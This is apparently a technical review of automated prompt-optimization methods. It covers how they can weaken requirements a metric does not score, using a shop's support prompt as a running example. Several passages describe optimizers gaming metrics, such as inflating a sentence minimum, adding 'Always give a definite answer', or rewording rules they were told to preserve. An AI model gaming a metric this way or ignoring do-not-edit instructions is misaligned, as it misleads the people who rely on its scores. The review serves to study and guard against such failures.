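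Dong and colleagues tested CAPO on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, with two task models. The objective was task completion, with limits on requests for a human agent, excess tool calls and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six settings. GEPA and an older optimizer, APO, each met every limit in only one setting, and MOPO, which ranks prompts by Pareto dominance, did so in none.

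All the optimizers received the same measurements. GEPA and APO combined them with equal weights, so a prompt's score could rise even if it did worse on one requirement. In the airline tasks with GPT-5.1, GEPA raised task completion from 55 to 65 percent, but excess tool calls rose from 92 to 152 percent, further above the limit of 80 percent. Including every requirement in the metric is therefore not enough if a gain on one can offset a loss on another.

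The comparison makes CAPO's advantage look larger than it may be. Some of the failures were tiny: in one setting, MOPO missed only the length limit, by about 20 characters out of 5,000. The completion rates move in steps of 5 or 2.5 points, which suggests only 20 to 40 test tasks per setting. CAPO's limits also had a price. Dong and colleagues write that its best acceptable prompt at least matched the initial prompt's completion rate everywhere, but their results table gives 45 percent against 55 for the airline tasks with GPT-5.1. (The initial prompt broke two of the limits there.)

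### Requirements that nobody has listed

All of these methods need a list of requirements, and prompt writers rarely have a complete one. Yang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant whose prompt describes its tone and tells it not to handle bookings. The prompt doesn't mention visas or bad weather, although a traveler would want to know about both.

Models fill some of these gaps by themselves. In 41 percent of the cases where a prompt left out a requirement, the model still met it at least 98 percent of the time. The figure was 71 percent for format requirements but only 23 percent for conditional ones, such as warning about the weather when it matters. The shop's rule about passing angry customers to a colleague is conditional, so the model may not follow it unless told to. The rule also applies to few conversations, so an author could easily forget to score it.

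Defenders of free rewriting can reply that authors should make better lists of requirements. Yang and colleagues drew theirs from existing prompts, a model's suggestions of what might go wrong, and errors in actual outputs, and then had people select the important requirements. The list also improved optimization. When an existing optimizer used one overall rating from 1 to 10, compliance on the travel task fell from 80.3 to 78.5 percent. With a separate check for each requirement, it rose to 81.1 percent, and the average gain over the three tasks was 5.8 points. These figures cover only the listed requirements, so they don't show how many important ones were missing.

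The rival approaches also have trouble with unwritten requirements. For example, an author can't freeze a sentence about privacy if the seed prompt doesn't contain one. But staying close to a prompt that already works well may preserve good behavior that nobody has described, which a metric can't do.

Authors also change their minds about what they want. Yang and colleagues describe developers who start with a simple prompt, notice behavior they dislike, and add instructions to correct it. The shop's author probably had no opinion about opening summaries until she saw one. She can add a check for them and run the optimizer again, but she has to read outputs to learn that she needs the check, and the next winning prompt may produce something else she hadn't considered. Yang and colleagues add that when a checker and human annotators disagree, the requirement may be ambiguous, and the author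 then needs to rewrite the requirement as well as the check.

Even a listed requirement can go wrong if its check is one-sided. Distyl, a company that promotes its own optimizer, describes a task that required at least 50 sentences of output. TextGrad's optimized prompt asked for at least 65, which makes the output more likely to pass the check but also gives the user a longer text than the task requires. Distyl also found prompts that, for the same reason, banned far more words than the task did. An author can add an upper limit after seeing the problem, but including one from the start takes some foresight.

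### Whether extra criteria stall the search

A longer list of criteria can make the search itself less effective. Darshan and Divekar (2026), in *When Gradients Collide*, used a version of TextGrad to optimize prompts for a model that scores summaries on fluency, relevance, coherence and consistency. They measured how well the model's scores correlated with the rankings of human experts. In 6 of the 8 configurations that put all four criteria in one prompt, no optimized prompt beat the initial one, which just asked for a rating from 1 to 5. The other two configurations optimized each criterion separately, and both improved.

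Darshan and Divekar propose two causes. The first is vague feedback. When one model wrote suggestions for all four criteria together, another model rated their focus on a single criterion at 3.7 out of 10, compared with 9.0 when the first model handled each criterion separately. But some configurations with focused feedback also stalled, so they looked for a second cause in the finished prompts. They combined the best separately optimized instructions for the four criteria. The correlation was 0.220, worse than both the separate prompts (0.305) and the initial one (0.284). One instruction had grown to about 800 tokens while another still had about 4, and they suspect that the long instructions drew attention away from the short ones.

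When Darshan and Divekar repeated the experiment with stronger models (DeepSeek v4), all four joint configurations improved, by 0.026 to 0.039. Separate optimization gained 0.117, but it started much lower, and the joint prompts ended slightly ahead (0.409 to 0.429, compared with 0.403). This suggests that the stall depends heavily on the models. The study used one dataset and three runs per configuration, and its optimizer could edit only the four instructions, so it didn't test completely free rewriting. Instructions for scoring a summary on four scales are also arguably harder to combine in one prompt than instructions to answer a question correctly, briefly and with a citation.

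The penalty for violations also matters. In one of Han and Kim's conditions, where an answer scored zero if it broke any requirement, MIPROv2 returned the initial prompt in all six of its question-answering runs. Answers from the initial prompt broke the strict format rule on more than 90 percent of items, mostly by putting formatting marks around the answer, so the search began with a score near zero. Han and Kim couldn't establish why MIPROv2 never adopted a new prompt. GEPA and TextGrad did find new prompts under the same scoring rule, but their accuracy on HotpotQA was 6 and 14 points lower than without it. An all-or-nothing score gives no credit for fixing one of two violations, whereas a CAPO-style score rises with each violation that a rewrite removes.

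## The case for text the optimizer may not edit

Scoring every requirement takes a reliable check for each one. An author who already knows which sentences must survive can more easily put them where the optimizer can't change them. The shop's author doesn't need a citation checker to keep the words "Cite the paragraph you relied on" in her prompt. On this view, the metric will always leave something out, so the author should protect the most important text directly.

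### Asking the proposer and blocking the edit

Many optimizers protect text only by instructing the proposer to preserve it. NVIDIA's *nat.agent.prompt_optimizer.prompt* contains its agent toolkit's instructions to the proposer, which are to keep the intent, drop no critical instruction, and "confirm the task, objective, and intent are preserved". The proposer must also return only the new prompt, without explanation, so the user never sees a confirmation. The same instructions encourage adding rules, replacing ambiguous verbs and wrapping outputs in JSON or XML. A proposer that followed these suggestions could cause the shop's customers to receive replies in JSON.

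*APEX* (2026) gives its proposer stricter instructions. The proposer must leave placeholders (the slots that software fills with each input) unchanged, and it may not alter any instruction outside the passage chosen for revision. It must also confirm in writing that specific constraints survive. But it may adjust the wording of nearby sentences for flow, and a proposer could easily treat "where helpful" as such an adjustment.

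These requests probably prevent some damage. But a proposer that writes out the whole prompt can change any word in it, and a search gives it many chances to do so. If a version with forbidden edits scores higher, the optimizer keeps it. *SPLICE* (Acharya, Studans and colleagues, 2026) tested a "do not edit" instruction on a rule that lowered the score. The proposer never deleted the rule, but it reworded it in most candidates.

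The alternative is to assemble the prompt from pieces and let the proposer write only some of them. Acharya and colleagues appended the same sentence about the answer format to every prompt for one set of science questions. Several older tools can do something similar. TextGrad users can split a prompt into several variables and turn off updates for some of them, and AlphaEvolve, which evolves computer programs, changes only the code that the user has marked. SPLICE applies the idea to named sections within a prompt and also analyzes the drawbacks of doing so.

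### How SPLICE freezes a block

SPLICE treats a prompt as a series of blocks. Each block i has a set of texts that it may contain, written V with the subscript i, and the seed's text is always in the set. To make a prompt, SPLICE picks one text for each block and an order for the blocks. A frozen block is a block whose set has only one member, the seed text:

$$\mathcal{V}_i = \{v_i^{(0)}\}$$

Nobody has to list the texts for the other blocks. Their sets contain whatever the proposer might write.

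The shop's author could divide her prompt like this:

| Block | Seed text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer the customer's question from the policy text. | Open |
| Advice | (empty) | Open |
| Citation | Cite the paragraph you relied on. | Frozen |
| Gaps | If the policy doesn't address the question, say "not covered". | Frozen |
| Complaints | If the customer is angry or mentions legal action, pass the conversation to a colleague. | Frozen |
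| Length | Keep the answer under 60 words. | Frozen |

The search starts with a pool that contains only the seed. A round then works as follows:

1. The task model runs under every prompt in the pool on a new batch of training questions.
2. A critic model reads the results and notes what to keep and what to repair in each open block. It doesn't comment on the frozen blocks.
3. The proposer writes several new versions of each prompt (three to five in the published runs). Each version changes the text of one open block or the order of the blocks. The proposer also sees which recent changes raised the top score.
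4. SPLICE puts each new version together, with the seed text in every frozen block, and scores it on the validation questions.
5. The old and new prompts compete for places in the pool, which holds four or five. Most places go to the highest scores. SPLICE can reserve a place for a competitive prompt with a different parent, so that the pool doesn't fill up with near-copies.
6. If the top score has stopped rising, the search ends and returns the top prompt.

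A prompt keeps its validation score while it stays in the pool, and a new prompt can replace the leader only by scoring higher. The top score therefore never falls, and the final prompt scores at least as well as the seed on the validation questions, though not necessarily on new ones. Some older optimizers lack this property. ProTeGi, for example, keeps only the new versions after each round, so it can permanently lose a good prompt.

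Suppose the shop's seed prompt scores 70. The proposer adds the sentence about payment methods to the advice block, and the score rises to 76. Adding "Always give a definite answer" to the same block raises it to 83. The next round produces a new task block that scores 80, so the prompt that scored 83 stays in the lead. The proposer can never remove the word limit or add "where helpful" to the citation rule.

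But the winning prompt now has "Always give a definite answer" in an open block and the "not covered" rule in a frozen one. The rule that keeps the leading prompt also keeps this contradiction, because removing the new sentence would lower the score. The proposer could even write "Citations are optional" in the advice block. Freezing guarantees only the wording, and Acharya and colleagues found that a model obeyed a frozen rule less often once SPLICE had optimized the text around it. A frozen sentence may also move unless the author fixes the order of the blocks.

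An optimizer can make large gains while a short format rule stays fixed. In SPLICE's published prompts for AIME competition math problems, the seed had an objective, a frozen line about the form of the answer, and three empty blocks for a role, an approach and examples. SPLICE filled the empty blocks with a five-step method, a list of common mistakes and five worked examples. With GPT-4.1 Mini as the task model, it scored 64.4, compared with 49.3 for the baseline and 59.3 for GEPA. The comparison with GEPA doesn't isolate the effect of freezing, though, because SPLICE's search also differs from GEPA's in other ways.

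In the optimized prompt for a set of grade school math problems, the block meant for the model's role contains a passage headed "CRITICAL FORMAT RULES", which bans LaTeX and commas in numbers. The names of the blocks don't limit what the proposer writes in them, so an author has to read the whole prompt to find all the formatting rules.

### The price of freezing

Acharya and colleagues derive an upper bound on how far freezing can lower the best available score:

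$$F(x_{\text{all}}) - F(x_{\text{mut}}) \le \frac{1}{\gamma} \sum_{i\ \text{frozen}} \max_{v} \big[F(x_0[i:=v]) - F(x_0)\big]$$

F is the average score over all possible task inputs. x_all is the best prompt when every block can be edited, x_mut is the best prompt that leaves the frozen blocks unchanged, and x₀ is the seed. The term in brackets is the change in score from replacing only block i of the seed with the text v. The submodularity ratio γ is at most 1, and the bound requires it to be above 0.

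For each frozen block, the author works out how much the seed's score could rise if she rewrote only that block. She adds up these gains and divides the sum by γ. Suppose the best possible rewrites would gain 1 point for the citation block, 5 for the "not covered" block, 2 for the word limit and none for the complaints rule. The total is 8, so freezing all four blocks loses at most 8 points if γ is 1 and at most 16 if γ is 0.5.

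The division by γ allows for edits that are worth more together than separately. Let g(A) be the gain over the seed from making a set of edits A. Then

$$\gamma = \min_{L,S}\ \frac{\sum_{e \in S}\big[g(L \cup \{e\}) - g(L)\big]}{g(L \cup S) - g(L)}$$

Here L is a set of edits already made and S is a set of further edits to other blocks. The numerator is the sum of the gains from making each edit in S by itself, and the denominator is the gain from making them all together. The minimum is over every L and S for which the joint gain is positive. If rewriting the "not covered" rule gains 5 points, removing the word limit gains 2, and doing both gains 14, the ratio is 7/14, or 0.5.

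The ratio γ can fall to zero when frozen blocks repeat a rule. Suppose the author repeats her rule about gaps by adding "Never guess" in a second frozen block. Deleting either sentence alone might not change the score, because the other still stops the model from inventing refund rules, but deleting both raises it by 10. The separate gains are then zero and the joint gain is 10, so γ is zero and the bound doesn't apply. This case is plausible because careful authors repeat important rules.

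The proof starts from the best prompt with every block open to editing and restores the seed text in the frozen blocks. The restricted search could also reach the resulting prompt, so freezing loses at most the gain from the changes that were undone. That gain is a joint one, and γ limits how far it can exceed the sum of the separate gains.

These separate gains are relative to a prompt whose open blocks are already optimized. The formula measures them from the seed prompt instead, so Acharya and colleagues must also assume that editing a frozen block doesn't become more valuable once the open blocks have improved. The shop's word limit could violate this assumption. Removing the limit may gain nothing under the seed prompt, whose answers are short anyway, but gain 6 points after the optimizer has added advice that takes more words to follow. If the word limit were the only frozen block,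 the formula would put the loss from freezing it at zero when the real loss was 6 points.

Acharya and colleagues write that nobody can measure either factor in practice. Estimating γ for a given task would require testing many combinations of edits. The gains depend on the best possible rewrite of each frozen block, and finding it would mean running the search with that block open, which the prompt's author has ruled out. The researchers call their result "a shape rather than a budget". It supports the general expectation that freezing text sacrifices little improvement when that text has little effect on the score.

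An author can estimate how much freezing a block lowers the score by running the optimizer twice, once with the block frozen and once with it editable, and never deploying the second prompt. Acharya and colleagues did this with a rule they had designed to conflict with the metric, and the frozen version scored 10.5 points lower on the validation questions. The estimate is rough because neither run is likely to find the best prompt available to it.

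The loss from freezing text is also measured in points on the target metric, which doesn't count whether the frozen requirement is met. The shop's author would gladly give up any points gained by weakening her "not covered" rule. A large loss may mean that the frozen wording is poor or that meeting the requirement lowers the score, and the author has to read the rewritten block to find out which.

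### Methods that edit one section at a time

Other optimizers divide a prompt into sections but don't permanently protect any of them from edits. *From Monolithic to Modular* (Kulin, Zhuravlev and colleagues, 2026) describes SAPO, which uses segments for role, context, tasks and output format. In each round, a language model divides the current prompt into these four segments, compares the five best and five worst results on the training data, and labels each segment strong or weak. The same model then writes five new prompts, with instructions to preserve the strong segments and revise the weak ones. SAPO accepts the best new prompt only if it improves the validation score. If several tie, it picks the one with the smallest edit distance from the current prompt.

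SAPO had a higher average score than the five other optimizers it was compared with, including GEPA. On GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 0.828 over five tasks, and the runner-up averaged 0.772. Kulin and colleagues attribute the gains to edits that interfere less with one another.

However, the method has two weaknesses as protection for the author's intent. First, the model returns complete prompts, so it can still change a segment it was told to preserve. Second, a segment counts as strong when it is associated with high scores, so the requirements that the metric penalizes get the least protection, even though they need it most. In the shop's data, "not covered" replies always count as wrong, so the segment containing that rule would look weak and become a target for revision.

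*Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) also divides the prompt into a fixed set of sections, one of them for constraints, and a critic writes separate feedback for each. The optimizer can still revise the text of every section, including the constraints.

*Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) limits the kinds of edits as well as their location. Each prompt has six sections, and the search evolves a separate sequence of edits for each one. An edit can swap, delete, restore, duplicate, paraphrase or shorten words, phrases or sentences. A formal grammar determines which edits are possible in each section and allows the search to drop four of the sections, including the output format.

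None of these edits is meant to add new information, so the search is unlikely to produce "Always give a definite answer", but it could still delete "under" from "under 60 words". In Hazman and colleagues' experiments, 7 of the 12 final prompts had at least one section that the search had left unedited, and no prompt had lost a section. They take this as a sign that the search avoids unnecessary edits. But the search kept those sections because the edited versions didn't score higher, and removing them might have scored higher on a different metric.

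*SkillOpt* (2026) comes closer to freezing part of the text. It optimizes written skills for agents and protects one section from the edits made at each step. A slower process may rewrite that section at the end of each pass if the result does well enough on held-out data. The section therefore changes less often, but the optimizer can still replace all of it.

### Choosing what to freeze

The easiest text to choose for freezing is text that software has to read. Hazman and colleagues ran OPRO, an optimizer that bases new prompts on the scores of earlier ones, on a task with the labels "hateful" and "not hateful". OPRO replaced the labels with "Positive" and "Negative", and Gemma2 9B's accuracy fell from 83 percent to zero. Freezing the labels would have prevented this, although the prompt's author would almost certainly have noticed a score of zero anyway.

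The author may need to freeze worked examples too, because a model can learn a format from them. Hazman and colleagues found that another optimizer, PromptWizard, had edited an example until it no longer followed the output format the prompt required. The task model's answers then became almost impossible for a program to read. Freezing only the format instructions might not have helped. *POaaS* (2026) describes a service that leaves examples unchanged and edits only the final question.

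It is harder to decide whether to freeze the task instructions, because optimizing them often helps most. Kulin and colleagues took their finished prompts and restored one segment at a time to its original wording. Restoring the tasks segment lowered the score by 0.10 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and by 0.28 on grade school math. Restoring the context lowered it by only 0.003. This suggests that an author could freeze the context with almost no loss but would lose much of the benefit of optimization by freezing the tasks. The test probably overstates the loss somewhat, because the other segments had developed alongside the new wording and could have adapted to the original if it had been frozen from the start.

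Freezing a clause also preserves any mistake or vagueness in it. If Opsahl-Ong and colleagues had frozen the misspelled name of the iris species, the optimizer could have used another block to work around the mistake but never corrected it. "Cite the paragraph you relied on" is vague because it doesn't specify whether to give a number or a quotation. The shop's author could freeze that sentence and leave an open block next to it for details. The optimizer might then add "Give the paragraph number in brackets after the answer", but it might also add an exception she doesn't want.

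Sometimes a sentence contains both a requirement and wording that the optimizer could usefully change. The author left "Answer the customer's question from the policy text" open because she wanted better instructions for the task. But "from the policy text" is a requirement, and an optimizer could change it to "from the policy text and general knowledge of retail". She would do better to put the requirement in a frozen block, as "Use only the policy text", and leave the rest open. SPLICE accepts whatever division into blocks the user provides, so she has to make this decision herself.

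Acharya and colleagues argue that an author can't know in advance which clauses an optimizer will sacrifice. In their test, even the optimizers free to edit everything left the safety text, the output format and the tool description alone, and changed only the rule that lowered the score. This is a reason to freeze more short requirements than seem necessary, since freezing text that the optimizer would have left alone does little harm. But the result comes from one task and one task model, and an author can sometimes predict the conflict. The shop's author could have noticed that her data contained no questions for which "not covered" was the right answer.

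The author can still change a frozen block. She can let the optimizer edit the citation block in a separate run, review the wording it selects, and copy that wording into the frozen block herself if it still describes what she wants.

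## The case for limiting how far a prompt may move

With a distance limit, an author doesn't have to decide in advance which sentences matter, as she would if she froze text. The optimizer may change any sentence, but each new prompt has to stay close to an earlier one, in wording or in estimated meaning.

Small changes to a prompt should be safer than large ones, even if they gain less, because people come to trust a metric by comparing its scores with answers they have read. The shop's author has read many answers from her seed prompt, so she knows roughly when a high score goes with a good answer. If a new prompt differs by a few words, most of its answers will resemble ones she has seen, and the score should mean about what it meant before. A heavily rewritten prompt may produce kinds of answers she never considered when she chose the metric, and the metric is more likely to misjudge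 those.

A limit can be a hard bound or a penalty:

$$\max_p\ g(p)\ \text{ subject to }\ d(p,p_0)\le\delta \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_p\ \big[g(p)-\lambda\,d(p,p_0)\big]$$

Here g is the target metric, d is a distance and p₀ is the prompt to stay close to. The hard bound rules out any prompt farther than δ from p₀, however well it scores, while the penalty allows any distance if the gain in score is large enough. A larger λ requires a larger gain for the same distance.

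Either form can exclude the wrong edits. Suppose the harmful sentence "Always give a definite answer" raises the shop's score by 7 points, and a useful sentence about payment methods raises it by 6. Adding the harmful sentence changes the seed by a normalized edit distance of 0.10, while adding the useful one, which is 14 words long, changes it by 0.24. A penalty removes the harmful sentence only if λ is above 70 points per unit of distance, but it removes the useful one if λ is above about 25.

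### A cap on changed wording

*POaaS* contains an unusually explicit distance limit. The system corrects individual user queries before a small language model answers them, so it is not a prompt optimizer in the sense used so far, but an optimizer could apply the same checks to a standing prompt. It handles a query like this:

1. Simple rules score the query for typos, completeness, fluency and clarity. If the scores are good enough, the query goes to the model unchanged.
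2. Otherwise, the system calls up to three specialist models. The Cleaner fixes typos, the Paraphraser improves the phrasing, and the Fact-Adder supplies up to three short facts.
3. The system compares each result with the original query and discards it if it has drifted too far or grown too long.
4. It merges the remaining edits. If none remain, it sends the original query.

The drift score combines three measures of lexical similarity:

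$$D = 1 - (0.5\,S_{\text{seq}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{jac}} + 0.2\,S_{\text{tok}})$$

S_seq measures how much of the two texts consists of matching runs of characters. S_jac is a weighted average of the Jaccard similarities of three-character sequences (weight 0.6) and word pairs (weight 0.4). S_tok is the overlap in single words, with common words like "the" counting one fifth as much as others. The system also lists the numbers, quotations, web and email addresses and probable names in the original. If fewer than 80 percent of these remain, it adds 0.2 times the missing share to the drift.

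An edit from the Cleaner may drift by up to 0.15, or more if the query has many typos. The Paraphraser's cap is 0.08, rising to 0.13 for unclear queries. Clean queries have an overall cap of 0.18. The merged query may be at most 2.4 times as long as the original.

Applied to the shop's 45-word prompt, the formula gives these results:

| Edit | Drift | Within the Paraphraser's cap? |
|---|---|---|
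| "Cite the paragraph" becomes "Don't cite the paragraph" | about 0.02 | Yes |
| The word limit changes from 60 to 90 | about 0.13 | No |
| The citation rule becomes "Name the passage that supports your reply" | at least 0.15 | No |

The list of protected items catches the changed number, which would otherwise have a drift of only 0.03. It would miss the same change in a prompt with ten such items, because 90 percent of them would be unchanged. The reversed rule passes easily. Besides the drift score, POaaS uses language models to check whether an edit drops a constraint or changes the meaning.

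The system decides whether to leave a query alone based only on its form. The quality score is 1 minus the largest of four faults: the typo score, and the amounts by which completeness, fluency and clarity fall short of 0.70, 0.80 and 0.70. The system skips a query if its quality is above 0.75 and its typo score is below 0.20. The shop's seed prompt would meet both conditions, so the system would leave it unchanged even if it described the task badly.

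The published settings make this rule even more cautious than it appears. With the penalties that POaaS lists, the shortfall in completeness can't exceed 0.15, and the other two shortfalls stay below 0.25. So the rule would skip every query whose typo score is below 0.20, however incomplete or unclear the query is. This is hard to reconcile with the reported gains on clean queries.

Those gains are modest. On three reasoning tests, average accuracy rose from 63.7 to 66.0 percent for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and from 70.1 to 71.5 percent for one with 8 billion. When the experimenters deleted 15 percent of the words in each query, the smaller model scored 40.2 percent without the method and 47.6 percent with it. Three optimizers that rewrite prompts freely did worse than no optimization. One, PromptWizard, reduced the smaller model's average from 63.7 to 48.8 percent.

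The comparison between POaaS and rival optimizers has a confounder, because the rivals had to use the same small model as their proposer. They added between 2,840 and 4,180 tokens to each prompt, while POaaS added an average of 48. A stronger proposer might have written better long prompts, so the comparison is weaker evidence for small edits than it looks.

The ablations don't settle the matter either, because they remove the specialists but never the drift bound, the length cap or the skip rule. Without the Fact-Adder, the specialist that adds new text, the smaller model's gain on clean queries fell from 2.3 points to 0.5, so most of that gain came from this specialist. POaaS lists no separate drift cap for it, and a query that reached the length limit through additions alone would have a drift of about 0.5.

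### Giving distant prompts less weight in training

Mohamed and colleagues apply the limit while training the proposer. Their method, Sem-DPO, trains a small language model to rewrite people's requests for images. It builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other.

To make the pairs, a model wrote several new versions of each of 50,000 requests. The image generator Stable Diffusion drew a picture for each version, and a model that predicts human preferences scored the pictures. In each pair, the version with the higher-scoring picture became the "chosen" prompt and the other became the "rejected" prompt. DPO then makes the chosen prompt more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring the change in each prompt's probability against a fixed copy of the model being trained.

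Nothing in this process compares the chosen prompt with the request. If someone asks for a tree house and the best picture shows a castle, DPO learns to write prompts for castles. Sem-DPO therefore multiplies each pair's contribution to the training loss by a weight:

$$W = e^{-\alpha\, d(x,\,y_w)} \qquad \mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,W \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

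x is the request, y_w the chosen prompt and y_l the rejected one. π is the model in training, π_ref is the fixed copy, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the fixed copy restrains the training. The distance d is the cosine distance between embeddings. With α at 8, the value in the main experiments, a chosen prompt at a distance of 0.05 from the request gets a weight of 0.67. At a distance of 0.3, the weight is 0.09.

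The weight makes the model learn less from distant prompts, but it doesn't penalize the model for writing them. If every chosen prompt were equally far from its request, all the weights would be equal, and the same model would minimize this loss and the ordinary DPO loss.

Mohamed and colleagues describe Sem-DPO as keeping prompts within a provably bounded distance of the original. The relevant proof uses the triangle inequality:

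$$\lVert e(x) - E(G(y)) \rVert \;\le\; \lVert e(x) - e(y) \rVert + \epsilon$$

The distance between the embedding of the request x and the embedding of the picture G(y), drawn from the optimized prompt y, can't be larger than the distance between the two prompts plus ε, the largest distance between any prompt and its own picture. The proof assumes that the image generator is good enough for ε to be small. It takes the distance between the prompts as given and doesn't show that training with the weights keeps that distance below any particular value. The guarantee therefore covers the step from prompt to picture but not the change from x to y, which an optimizer controls.

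A second proof compares Sem-DPO's weights with a hard filter that discards every pair beyond a distance τ. It gives M(1 − e^(−ατ)) as the upper bound on the difference in loss, where M is the largest loss for any pair. But a pair just beyond τ has a weight of about e^(−ατ) under Sem-DPO and zero under the filter, so the loss for that pair can differ by nearly Me^(−ατ), which exceeds the stated bound when ατ is small.

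The experimental results are better than the proofs. The table gives average CLIP scores, which measure how well a picture matches the request, for 200 requests from each of three collections:

| Model writing the prompts | Collection | User's own prompt | DPO | Sem-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | COCO | 0.260 | 0.256 | 0.262 |
| Qwen-1.5B | DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.248 | 0.263 |
| Qwen-1.5B | Lexica | 0.268 | 0.255 | 0.273 |
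| GPT-2 | COCO | 0.260 | 0.240 | 0.264 |
| GPT-2 | DiffusionDB | 0.260 | 0.243 | 0.253 |
| GPT-2 | Lexica | 0.268 | 0.242 | 0.260 |

In all six cases, ordinary DPO produced pictures that matched the request less well than those from the user's own prompt. Sem-DPO beat DPO in all six and the user's prompt in four. Its advantage over DPO ranges from about 2 to 10 percent, somewhat less than the 8 to 12 percent in the paper's summary.

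Sem-DPO also scored higher than DPO in every case on two other models that predict human preferences. Neither model had supplied the training scores, so the result supports the argument for staying close to the original prompt. But the weights and the CLIP score both rely on CLIP embeddings, so both could miss a change in meaning that those embeddings don't capture, such as a dropped "no".

The limit worked best at a strength in the middle of the range. In one set of tests, the CLIP score peaked at about 0.272 with α at 4 and fell to 0.266 with α at 15. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that very strong weighting discards too much of the training signal.

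### Asking for minimal changes

The simplest way to limit how far a prompt moves is to ask the proposer, the language model that rewrites it, to limit its changes. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) describes an optimizer that compares outputs. In each round, it picks two prompts from a pool and runs the task model with each. A language model reads the outputs and a list of criteria, but not the prompts, and decides which output is better and why. In a separate call, the proposer uses this feedback to rewrite the losing prompt, and the new version joins the pool.

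A variant, PrefPO-Minimal, adds one line to the rewriting instructions, calling for "minimal changes to the prompt and not adding things adhocly". No program measures how far the prompt has moved or rejects a large edit.

Singhal and colleagues tested both versions on 148 writing tasks with rules that a program can check, such as a required closing sentence. They optimized each task's prompt separately over 15 rounds and ran the selected prompt 20 times. A prompt passed the strict test only if all 20 outputs followed the rules.

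| | PrefPO | PrefPO-Minimal |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical similarity to the seed prompt | 0.198 | 0.418 |
| Length compared with the seed | 4.7 times | 2.2 times |
| Prompts passing the strict test | 82.4% (± 6.1) | 75.7% (± 7.1) |
| Average share of outputs passing | 91.5% (± 3.8) | 88.7% (± 4.3) |

The extra line clearly affected the wording, but whether it hurt performance is less certain. The strict pass rates correspond to 122 and 112 of 148 prompts, and their 95 percent intervals overlap. Treating the two results as independent gives a difference of 6.7 points with an interval from about −3 to 16, so the data are consistent with both no loss and a serious one. Because both versions worked on the same 148 tasks, a task-by-task comparison could have narrowed this range.

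The similarity figures are averages over every prompt in the final pool, so they don't tell us how close the selected prompts were to their seeds. Still, one published example shows what a request for small edits can avoid. The seed asked for a poem about two people meeting in a coffee shop, ending with a set question. PrefPO-Minimal's version had 302 characters. TextGrad's had 4,002 and banned apostrophes, contractions and accented letters throughout the poem. Both passed every time. (PrefPO-Minimal also gamed the criteria slightly less often than PrefPO, by a language model's judgment.)

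### Carrying earlier text forward

Another way to keep prompts close is to put old text back after each rewrite. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *RIOT*, do this sentence by sentence. In each round, their optimizer uses TextGrad to write three new versions of the prompt and picks the one that a language model finds least predictable, to encourage variety. It then merges this version with the previous prompt:

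1. It splits both prompts into sentences and computes an embedding for each.
2. It keeps an old sentence if some new sentence has a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to it.
3. It keeps a new sentence if no old sentence has a similarity of 0.5 or more to it.
4. The sentences that remain form the next prompt.

The merge can restore a rule that the proposer weakens, but not one that it deletes. If the proposer changes "Cite the paragraph you relied on" to "Cite the paragraph where helpful", the two sentences will probably be similar enough for the merge to restore the old wording. But if the proposer deletes the word limit, no new sentence resembles it, so the merge leaves it out.

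A moderate rewording can be worse than a slight or an extensive one. Suppose the old citation rule and its replacement have a similarity of 0.6, and neither resembles any other sentence. The old rule is dropped because 0.6 is below 0.75, and the new one is dropped because 0.6 is above 0.5, so the prompt no longer mentions citations.

Merging appeared to help a great deal on grade school math problems, with accuracy of 81.2 percent on 100 test questions, compared with 68.8 percent without it. But accuracy fell by 11.2 points when Zhou and colleagues loosened the first threshold until the merge kept nearly every old sentence. In this test, carrying some text forward worked better than carrying forward none or nearly all of it.

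The result also depended on the embedding model. With an older model, accuracy was 60.2 percent, the same as for the initial prompt. If that model scored almost any two sentences as similar, the merge would keep all the old sentences and add no new ones, which would explain why the accuracy was the same.

*Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) uses written advice instead of embeddings. One model reads the task model's wrong answers and recommends changes to the prompt. Another reads the correct answers and identifies which parts of the prompt contributed to them and should be kept or strengthened. This is meant to stop the optimizer from deleting a useful instruction while fixing an error and then having to rediscover it.

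Like SAPO's labels for strong and weak segments, this protects text that raises the score, so it would do little to preserve the shop's "not covered" and citation rules.

*TextReg* (2026) also gives its proposer two kinds of feedback, one about errors and one about keeping the prompt short and general. If the proposer can't satisfy both, it must apply the feedback about errors in full. The limit therefore doesn't hold when the search has found an error to correct, which is also when the prompt may lose a requirement that isn't scored.

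### Whether a nearby prompt can exploit the metric

The methods above limit a prompt's wording, its estimated meaning, or a proposer's freedom to edit, but the argument for small steps is about the model's behavior. Wahi separates limits on the text (an "artifact constraint") from limits on what the model does (a "behavioral constraint") and shows that only the second gives a mathematical guarantee.

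Let h(π) be the amount by which the metric overrates behavior π, the average metric score minus the average true quality. Wahi shows that

$$|h(\pi) - h(\pi_0)| \;\le\; M\sqrt{\frac{d(\pi,\pi_0)}{2}}$$

where π₀ is the behavior under the baseline prompt and d is the KL divergence averaged over inputs. M is the width of the range of possible errors. If the metric and the true quality both run from 0 to 1, the error on one answer lies between −1 and 1, so M is at most 2.

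The proof uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits the change in the probability of any set of outputs to at most √(d/2) when the KL divergence is d. The average of any quantity with range M therefore changes by at most M√(d/2).

In the earlier gift-card example, the share of answers with invented refund rules rose from 10 to 70 percent, a divergence of 1.03 in Wahi's direction. If one question in twenty is of this kind, the average divergence across all questions is about 0.05, and the bound allows the overrating to grow by up to 0.32. Suppose the metric gives one point to every invented rule and zero to every "not covered" reply, when the correct scores are the reverse. The overrating then grows by 0.06, well within the bound.

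The bound is too loose to have much practical use here. To guarantee that the overrating grows by no more than 0.05, the author would have to keep the average divergence below 0.00125. Even a harmless change in how answers begin can exceed that limit many times over. She would also need the probabilities of whole answers, which providers of hosted models may not supply. And the bound covers only growth in the metric's error, so if the metric already overrates the seed prompt's answers, they can stay overrated.

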